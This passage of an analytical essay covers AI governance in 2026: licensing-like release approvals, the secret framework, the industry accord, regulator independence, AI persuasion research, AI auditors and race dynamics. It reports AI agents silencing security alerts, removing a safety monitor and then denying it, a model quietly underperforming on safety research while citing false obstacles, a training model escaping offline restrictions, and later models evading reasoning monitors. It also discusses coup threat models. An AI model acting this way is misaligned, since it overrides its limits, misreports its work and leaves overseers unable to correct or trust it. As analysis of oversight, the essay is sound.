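| Length of restriction | 19 days for Fable 5 | About 12 days until approval |

Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general and had not singled Anthropic out, since OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the administration and still had to wait. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, instead interprets the episode in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) as OpenAI complying because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

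Both could be right, since a government can have an honest concern and still get its way through fear. The political right also objected to the arrangement. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it an involuntary system of approval for new models.

Officials could say what they tested during those 12 days and what result would have made them refuse. If no result would have, the delay wasn't a test. The list of partners matters too. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee an advanced model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. Nothing suggests this has happened, but a secret list would keep outsiders from knowing if it had.

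### Sixty pages

The June order gave officials 60 days to write the framework for early access. The White House said it had met the deadline, then told companies that it would not publish the result. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already seen a draft and sent edits, according to Fortune (2026), and five Democratic senators wrote to ask about it. Nolan (2026) reports complaints from smaller developers and raises the worry that Washington is quietly deciding who gets a head start. Both the companies and the government could be capturing oversight here, because the largest companies helped write rules that their competitors can't read, and the government can apply those rules without anyone checking.

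Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, from leaked details, that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining "state-of-the-art". Leaving out open models is hard to explain on safety grounds, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, whereas it can withdraw a closed one, as Anthropic did.

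The Next Web gives the best argument for secrecy, which is that a published framework would show sophisticated adversaries what the government does and doesn't check. The administration hadn't made this argument in public. Developers could also game a published threshold. Tech Policy Press notes that a company can keep a model's initial training under a limit on computing power and improve it cheaply afterwards. But the government could publish who conducts the review, how long it takes and how a company can appeal without causing either problem.

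Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) recounts that the nonprofit requested the AI framework documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index the government had to supply. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July, and the government claims exemptions for it covering classified information, material that another law keeps secret, and internal deliberation.

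The last of these fits poorly, because officials had called the framework complete and discussed it with companies. The government also says it can't separate out a single passage for release. That might be true of a test, but it is hard to believe of every line in a document that explains how companies should approach the government. A judge can settle the dispute without full publication by reading the seven pages in private and deciding how much of the secrecy protects the country.

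### The September accord

On 29 September, five weeks before the midterm elections, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text.

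The accord was a real change for those who worry about safety, and OpenAI then contracted with outside evaluators. Trump had dismissed fears of catastrophe as "a hoax", and his former AI adviser David Sacks had called outside assessments "pseudoscience". Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials had also distrusted evaluators because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often favour slowing AI down.

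The accord also let the president answer voters without new rules, after a poll had found that more than seven in ten preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised outside evaluation, so they gave up little. An "independent" assessment can also mean very little without standards. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio got four business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model before its release, although at least 20 are often necessary under the evaluators' own standard.

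*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the president called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". He said he would consult the industry and then name someone to oversee it. An overseer chosen this way could serve the president or the companies. The public could judge the accord by the auditors' names, contracts and findings, and above all by what happens to a company whose auditor reports a failure.

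### Who can be dismissed

The federal government already has a unit that tests AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In June officials told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of models while they carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo, which cites the Wall Street Journal. By November officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials cited in the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The article adds that some people welcome this because closeness to the president could bring the centre more money. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

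The administration could do all this without changing any law, because the centre belongs to an ordinary department. Congress has traditionally protected some regulators by setting them up as independent commissions. Their members serve fixed terms, and the president may remove them only for causes such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this limit on removal in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission.

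In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without accusing her of misconduct. Lower courts ordered her reinstatement. That September, over the dissent of three justices, the Supreme Court let the president keep her out of office while it considered *Trump v. Slaughter*, including whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. The interim order alone shows how little legal protection from removal may help in practice. A commissioner kept out of office during a lawsuit can't vote on a model that a developer wants to release next month. Anyone designing an AI regulator should therefore assume that a president can remove its head, whatever the statute promises. The justices have suggested that the Federal Reserve is a special case because of its unusual structure and history, but an AI agency would struggle to claim the same history.

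Supporters of a strong removal power argue that it makes regulators answer to someone voters can replace. A commissioner nobody can fire might drift toward the industry's view, as Olney predicted in 1892, and the public would be unable to remove her. This argument is good when a president's interests match the public's, but it is weaker for AI, because the president commands the military that buys the models and voters can't see most of the decisions. Voters also get only one vote every four years on everything a president does.

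### Could a small group seize power?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the worst outcome in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Forethought published in 2025. They apply to seizures of power the worry that Finnveden had raised about lasting regimes, that AI could replace the soldiers, officials and police who might refuse to obey. They see three main dangers:

- Leaders could deploy AI systems in the army and civil service that obey them personally, even when they break the law.
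- Someone inside a developer could give its models a secret loyalty, which could pass to later models if the company uses the earlier ones to build them.
- A few people could have sole access to the most capable systems and use them to plan, hack and design weapons far better than anyone who might resist.

The plotters could be generals, company executives or an elected president who gradually dismantles the limits on presidential power. In each case the conspiracy needs fewer people, so fewer people can leak it or quit.

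The argument depends on AI systems that do what the plotters want, and after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a general would be rash to rely on such systems for a coup. But plotters don't need perfect obedience from AI, just as they didn't need it from human soldiers, and developers are working hard to make models more reliable. Competition is another obstacle, because no group has a decisive advantage as long as several companies have models of similar ability. That could change if one developer automates its research and keeps the results to itself.

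Seizing a country also takes physical force, and no army consists mostly of machines. *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, argues that military coups succeed largely when the plotters convince other officers that they have already won. AI could help plotters do this by flooding the country with false reports, though the government's defenders could use it too. Armed machines would do more to reduce the plotters' need to win over other officers, because the machines wouldn't wait to see which side was winning.

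A sudden takeover by a machine army looks remote, but a gradual one would require much less. An elected leader who wants to watch opponents today has to employ thousands of analysts, some of whom will object. With capable AI, a few loyal officials might be enough. Mass domestic surveillance was one of the two uses that Anthropic refused the Pentagon, so their dispute was partly about whether a supplier can replace the official who would have refused. Outside inspectors who can find a dangerous model could also find one with a hidden loyalty, provided they don't answer to the person it is loyal to.

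### Two kinds of captor

A government that captures an oversight body can do more harm in a short time than a company can. Commerce shut off Fable 5 in an evening, while companies usually need years of lobbying to change a rule in their favor. A developer that loses the government's approval also can't get it elsewhere, whereas customers who distrust one developer can switch to another.

Companies face less scrutiny than governments. The White House refused to release its framework, but a lawsuit forced it to list every document it was withholding, with titles and dates. Outsiders have no equivalent way to make OpenAI list the releases its safety committee has reviewed. Companies can also abandon their own restraints. On 25 February, while many people were praising Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon, it dropped its central safety pledge not to train or deploy models until it had adequate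 safeguards. Its chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

An agency captured by companies tends to let dangerous models through, because companies mostly want weaker oversight. A government that captures an agency may instead be harsh to its critics and lenient to its friends. The leniency is the greater risk to everyone else, since a friend's dangerous model can do as much damage as a critic's.

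Protecting an agency from either the president or the industry can expose it to capture by the other. Commissioners whom the president can't remove deal regularly only with the industry, while an agency the president controls can resist the industry only as long as the president wants it to. Which danger is greater depends mostly on how much power the state already has. Where no law binds developers, even an honest official can do little to restrain companies, and the main risk is that nobody will stop them. Once officials can block a release, their own motives matter more. The United States reached that point in June 2026 without public criteria for using the power, and Congress has yet to write any.

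## Can AI systems mislead the people meant to correct them?

So far, the pressure on oversight has come from executives, investors, lawmakers and presidents. AI systems can also lead overseers to the wrong decision, even without a plan to do so. A chatbot can talk voters out of wanting a rule, a model can give an auditor a misleading account of the evidence, and an agent that its developer uses internally can weaken the monitoring meant to catch its mistakes.

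### How far a chatbot can move opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. The researchers believed it was the largest study of AI persuasion so far. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 models instructed to argue for it, and rated it again. The researchers compared the results with a control group that had no such conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, but they stayed for seven on average.

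A model told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for a model told only to be persuasive. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

Giving the models personal information added less than half a point on average, although people often fear that AI will tailor its arguments to each voter. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times the computing power would add only 1.6 points, whereas two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because of their later training. A small open model matched one version of GPT-4o after the researchers tuned it for persuasion, so a developer's safeguards on its own chatbot don't stop a campaign from building a persuasive one.

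The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% accurate. When they told the newer version of GPT-4o to rely on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive set-ups, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive than one that wasn't.

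Lin and colleagues found that short conversations with chatbots about real elections moved potential voters in three countries toward the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In the United States, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, estimates that political advertising usually shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. These figures are only roughly comparable, because a voter can move four points toward a candidate and still vote for the other one.

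In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues from the British group asked whether skilled humans could persuade people as well as AI can. They collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | Extra points for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
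| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. Its average reply was 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to a human's length and pace, it only tied with the coached debaters. Listeners were also bad at noticing falsehoods, and their sense of whether a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

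Most of the change didn't last. When the researchers followed up with 2,782 participants five to ten months later, usually at ten, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

### What it would take to sway a decision about AI

All these people had signed up for a paid study, and a campaign can't count on that much attention. If 5% of adults had a conversation like this about an AI law, average opinion across the population would move by about 0.6 points at first, and about 0.1 points of that would remain ten months later. That would barely reduce the two-thirds of voters who told an exit poll that AI would do more harm than good.

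Changing the outcome would require reaching a large part of the public shortly before a decision, or reaching the same people repeatedly. Few campaigns could do either, but the company behind a popular chatbot might do both, since hundreds of millions of people now use general-purpose chatbots each week. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that whoever controls the best systems could tilt a political contest by choosing which positions those systems argue for, and developers have an obvious interest in laws about AI. These experiments tested models that the researchers had instructed to persuade, so they don't show whether any commercial chatbot slants its answers about regulation. If one did, users would have trouble noticing, given how badly participants judged accuracy.

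A developer might gain more by mobilizing people who already agree with it than by persuading others. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. A chatbot could therefore generate many letters to lawmakers without changing many minds. Officials who counted the letters would overestimate how strongly the public felt, but reading the arguments would make them harder to fool.

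Signing a petition takes little effort, however, and the developer's opponents can use persuasive AI too. Their campaign would have to reach people through the same few chatbots or get their attention another way.

As a first defence, the EU's AI Act has required chatbots since 2 August 2026 to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested such a label on 1,500 UK adults the week before the rule took effect. A persuasive chatbot moved people by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it. People learned almost nothing from the label, since at least 98% in every group knew they were talking to an AI.

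A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its purpose, and their shift was smaller, at 6.3 points. Showing people what a chatbot has been told to do therefore halves its influence, at least the first time they see such a notice. But a developer that had slanted its chatbot would also write the notice, so the remedy works only if someone else can check the instructions.

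### When an AI reads the evidence

Overseers have more to read than people can manage. OpenAI uses a model to review tens of millions of its agents' interactions, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. The outsiders who investigated the attack on Hugging Face relied on another OpenAI model to get through the transcripts. Without this help, people would leave most of the evidence unread, so overseers often have to choose between using a flawed AI reader and having no reader at all.

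Anthropic had AI agents try to reduce ten known failures in small models, such as deception and flattery. It gave 28 experienced researchers the same task and up to eight hours to develop their methods. The agents' best methods beat the researchers' and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers might have done better with a month, but this is still good evidence that AI can make models safer when a test can show whether a fix worked.

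Much of safety research has no such test. To see how AI handles it, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals was better, and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers on 92 pairs. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. The paper estimates that another human expert would agree 77% of the time. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the best models at practical work, scored close to chance.

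The test is too small to rank the models, because each score could be off by about ten percentage points either way. Someone tossing a coin would get 46 pairs right on average and would reach Fable 5's 55 about one time in 25. Since the researchers tested many models, the best score may be partly due to luck.

The human figure also needs care because it measures agreement, and experts can share a mistake. Before the experts discussed the proposals, their preferences matched only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues raised this to 77% by letting them talk, keeping only the judgements they felt strongly about, and dropping close calls. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the humans nor the models had the resources to reach a considered opinion. Even so, a developer that let today's models choose its safety research would get confident explanations for choices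 that were not much better than random.

An AI auditor may also change its mind too easily. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, reports an experiment with 150 cases in which one AI made a decision and another audited it. The decisions concerned purchases, access to systems, and whether a model's published documentation disclosed enough about its weaknesses. In each case, the evidence fell slightly short of what the policy required.

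The auditor usually noticed the gap. After the audited AI had a chance to explain itself, the auditor switched to approval in about 12% of cases, despite receiving no new evidence. It often kept its doubts as caveats, so the report still looked careful. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and not to accept a polished explanation in place of evidence cut these reversals to 4%.

When the audited AI had no chance to reply, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases. If the true error rate were 12%, the auditor would still make no errors in 25 cases about 4% of the time, so the contrast is suggestive but not conclusive. The cases were artificial, and nobody has shown that auditors of real systems are swayed as often.

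The blogger suggests that an auditor who has objected that something lacks evidence should approve it only after seeing that evidence or explaining why it no longer matters. He concedes that this rule may be too rigid, because a good explanation can show that the auditor misread the facts. A human could handle those exceptions by reading only the cases in which the verdict changed, which would be a small share.

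### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In the auditing experiment, an AI influenced its overseer by arguing. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had interfered with oversight more directly while doing routine programming work. On 3 October, one agent silenced alerts meant for the company's security team. Three days later, another removed a safety monitor, then told the programmer it had not.

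OpenAI said that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but had taken ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. It did not class the incidents among its most severe, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that the company had also seen several cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI said it had no "satisfying explanation" and did not know whether the agents were overzealous or tended to evade monitoring.

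The right remedy depends on why an agent disables monitoring. An overzealous agent needs clearer instructions, but one that tends to avoid monitoring may find a reason to do so under almost any instructions. OpenAI is making monitoring harder to disable, which helps in both cases, and is testing whether its models look for reasons to avoid it. Its disclosure covers only the incidents it noticed, so it would omit any case in which an agent switched off a monitor and left no trace.

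On 4 November, two weeks after that disclosure, OpenAI reported a problem that was harder to spot. Its researchers had complained that when they used GPT-6 Astra for safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. OpenAI tested this by giving Astra matched programming tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist for the safety tasks and 16% for the others. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap, according to passages reproduced in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

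OpenAI thinks Astra was probably overcautious. Safety researchers often have to build harmful things, such as attacks on a model's safeguards, and Astra may have treated that work as suspect. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports that the gap nearly vanished when researchers excluded every attempt in which Astra's written reasoning expressed any ethical doubt. OpenAI also found that one of the automated graders used in training sometimes scored quiet withholding above an open refusal, though it could not establish that this caused the behaviour. It found no sign that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, but could not rule out motives absent from its written reasoning.

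If Astra was being overcautious, its motives are less worrying, but the damage to oversight is the same, because a researcher who doesn't know that the model held back may conclude that a safety method doesn't work. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that a well-behaved model would have told the user that it didn't want to help. Earlier models had done roughly that. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reports tests of four of them for the UK's AI Security Institute, which found no confirmed sabotage, though two models often refused to help with safety research. A refusal slows the work, but the researcher knows about it and can turn to another model.

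OpenAI's monitors did not flag Astra's underperformance as misbehaviour, which makes another of the company's results harder to interpret. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. Astra may have behaved better, or the monitors may have missed some of its misbehaviour. OpenAI could find out which by having people read a random sample of the unflagged tasks.

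Monitoring still catches some serious incidents. On 20 September, during training, an OpenAI research model got around the restrictions that kept it offline. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run went on for about two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then paused work with its most powerful models. The alert came quickly but the response was slow, which a company can fix by letting alerts stop a run automatically.

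Newer models may be harder to monitor. OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning in some tests, and more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage when they see both a model's reasoning and its actions, but expects reasoning alone to become nearly worthless as evidence. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had been warning OpenAI about losing this kind of evidence before it dismissed them.

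### Losing influence with nobody to blame

People could also lose control without any model hiding anything. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that small, ordinary improvements in AI could reduce human influence over the economy, culture and the state until people can no longer regain it.

Their argument is that institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because they need people to keep them running. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them reasonably content, and a company has to attract workers. If AI does this work, the institution can neglect people and still function. Competition pushes companies and countries to replace people, because those that keep humans in slower or costlier roles fall behind. People's loss of influence in one area then adds to their losses in others, as when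 companies that need fewer workers spend their gains on politics.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss as unintentional and spread across many AI systems. Small disruptions weaken society until some critical event sets off a catastrophe. This differs from the AI-enabled coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, because there is no plotter to expose.

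Oversight could erode gradually. If a regulator handed a tenth of its remaining human review to AI each year, always for good reasons such as a backlog or a tight budget, people would still do 35% of the work after ten years but only 12% after twenty. By then, few of the staff might know how to check the AI's conclusions, and officials would struggle to identify the year in which the regulator made its mistake.

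*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they share the assumption that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That is open to doubt, because people who are losing income or status tend to resist. American voters were already restricting data centres in November 2026, long before AI had replaced most workers. Defenders of the scenarios can answer that resistance works only while governments still need the people who resist. If both points are true, a backlash would have to come before governments stop needing those people.

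Delegation doesn't always mean losing control. Company directors rely on accountants, and ministers on civil servants, without understanding every calculation. They stay in charge because they can get a second opinion, replace the adviser and see whether the advice worked. AI could make second opinions much cheaper, which would give a small regulator or campaign group expertise that only companies can afford today. A second opinion is less useful if it comes from a model made by the same developer, since both models may make the same mistakes.

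Kulveit and colleagues make an argument about incentives and call for more research and data. An agency could start collecting data now by recording how often its staff overturn an AI's recommendation, how often those reversals prove correct, and whether staff could still do the job if the AI were unavailable for a month.

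## What happens when a race or an emergency raises the pressure?

Competition can make a developer ignore a warning it believes. Suppose companies A and B each find signs that their newest model deceives its testers. Each can stop training until it understands the problem, or continue. The table gives invented scores for how well each company does, with A's score first.

| | B stops | B continues |
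|---|---|---|
| A stops | 8, 8 | 1, 9 |
| A continues | 9, 1 | 4, 4 |

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, must each choose whether to continue or stop. If B stops, A scores 9 by continuing and 8 by stopping. If B continues, A scores 4 by continuing and 1 by stopping. A does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore continue and score 4, when both could have scored 8 by stopping. This can happen even if neither is reckless or badly informed. An employee who convinces A's managers that the danger is real still hasn't given them a reason to stop alone.

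A government could order both companies to stop and fine any that continued. A fine worth 2 points would remove the temptation to overtake a rival that had stopped, since 9 − 2 is less than 8, but not the fear of being the only one to stop, since 4 − 2 is still more than 1. Only a fine above 3 points makes stopping the better choice whatever the rival does. If a point were worth $1 billion, the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day for a violation would take more than eight years to reach $3 billion. An order that takes the model off the market, as the Commerce Department's did with Fable 5, works faster because the company can no longer sell it.

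The companies could also agree that each will stop for as long as inspectors confirm the other has stopped. If inspectors catch a cheating company early, its rival resumes work and both score 4. If they miss it, the cheater scores 9. A company does better by keeping the agreement if the chance of getting caught is above 20%. If getting ahead were worth 20 points instead of 9, that chance would have to be above 75%, so inspections must become more reliable as the gain from getting ahead grows.

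The severity of the warning matters too. If each company expects its own model to cause a disaster, each might value continuing alone at 7 instead of 9. Each would then prefer to stop if the other did, and credible assurances that the other will stop could be enough without a fine. An evaluator that both companies trust could supply those assurances, even though it can't give orders.

### More rivals and better information

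*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) extends this reasoning to any number of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins the race. Its AI then works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

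A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad to the team as a disaster. μ determines how much skill counts compared with cutting corners, because a team that drops every precaution gains only one point.

When no team knows anybody's skill, including its own, each of the *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*), and if that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety.

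The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ = 2 to show the chance of disaster.

| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's skill | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Information about skill raises the risk because teams can see when cutting corners would help them. A team that knows its skill is low takes risks to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close takes risks to stay ahead. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when skill counts for much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own skill. Extra teams then make it less likely that an unskilled, desperate team will win. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with five teams and 3%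 with two.

On this model, METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before could be dangerous, since it might persuade rivals to cut corners. But the model covers only information about skill, and its teams can't inspect each other's precautions or make a deal. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can get in the way of the trust an agreement needs. Developers should therefore publish their precautions, and share the details of their rate of progress with inspectors but not rivals.

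The model also assumes that a single winner takes everything and that a disaster ends the race. But in 2026 several companies sell AI models of similar ability, and everyone could still learn from the attack on Hugging Face. So the direction of the results is more useful than the percentages.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Frameworks were supposed to stop a company from lowering its standards under pressure, but Anthropic and OpenAI have made some of their standards depend on what their rivals do.

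Anthropic's first framework, published in 2023, was the strictest on this point. It tied the company's pledge to pause to a series of capability levels, each with its own required safeguards, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the pledge. The current edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic will do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

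Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. In the table, this is the case where a company stops alone and scores 1. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to.

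Under the policy, Anthropic still aims to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This conditional commitment could be more useful than a lone pause if rivals published matching ones.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the policy's rewrite, argues that Anthropic has been consistent, because earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. The post accepts that people could easily have thought the company had bound itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi treats the change as a matter of trust, because the company abandoned many of its earlier commitments. That criticism matters beyond Anthropic, because a joint pause depends on developers believing each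 other's promises, and a rival that has seen one promise abandoned has less reason to believe the next.

In return, Anthropic now has to publish risk reports and seek outside review of them. METR's criticism of the February report shows that outsiders can use these reports to find weaknesses in the company's arguments, which they couldn't do with a promise about the future. But Anthropic can still change the rules easily. It issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, whereas the first version lasted more than a year.

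The difference between the old promise and the new one already matters in practice. The policy sets a threshold at which AI has dramatically accelerated research, which Anthropic would reach if it observed or expected progress at double the earlier rate. METR's November estimate was close to that, though it used a somewhat different baseline. Anthropic recommends that any developer at this threshold make a strong argument that even insiders with the highest access couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models haven't acquired dangerous goals in training. Anthropic itself plans security research, central logs of critical development work, systematic tests of Claude and reports with outside review, which are demanding but don't oblige it to stop.

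OpenAI's framework, revised in April 2025, allows it to relax its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards" (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). The company said it would not do this lightly and would keep its safeguards at "a level more protective". That limits how far it could lower them, but safeguards that only have to be better than a careless rival's may still be poor.

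The same revision, described in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), moved the risk of AI persuading people on a large scale out of the framework and into the company's rules on model behaviour and political uses. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves the final decision with the company's leaders, who can reject the recommendations of its internal safety group. The board's safety committee oversees this process.

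Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024, and its revisions have added requirements. The latest, in April 2026, introduced a set of earlier-stage capability levels to track and raised the security standard for models that criminals might steal and misuse. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this an improvement, but finds the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on the company's own judgement.

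One developer without comparable safeguards could be enough to trigger OpenAI's exception. Suppose five developers each have an independent 90% chance of keeping such safeguards. The chance that all five do is 59%, so OpenAI could use the exception about two times in five. The company also decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, usually without seeing them. OpenAI could be required to name the rival, describe the missing safeguard and let an outside evaluator check both before relaxing a rule.

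These exceptions matter more now that lawmakers are basing legislation on the frameworks. If a statute requires a developer to publish and follow its own framework, as the FRONTIER Act would, the developer can use an exception it wrote and still comply with the law.

### What stopping cost OpenAI

Companies have also accepted real losses that no law required. The clearest examples are steps OpenAI took after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It first stopped using its most advanced models in research jobs that could run code or reach the internet.

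OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes the rest of the company's response. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and many other jobs involving Astra, its upcoming model, would stay paused until they met new security rules. The company wrote that the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

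OpenAI paused without waiting for anyone else. A few days earlier, Anthropic had argued in a 186-page risk report that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Axios reporters wrote that OpenAI had "blink[ed] first". In the two-company example, OpenAI should have done very badly. It didn't, because two weeks is a short time to overtake a leading company. Nobody has tried an open-ended pause, which the example fits better.

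The second pause followed the incident on 20 September, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI suspended all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models, and decided not to resume training the model involved. Work restarted on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

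The incident also tested a rule OpenAI had announced a month earlier. Staff who received a top-priority alert were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A reviewer acknowledged the September alert, yet the run continued well past that limit. According to OpenAI, the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which left people unsure whether to stop it.

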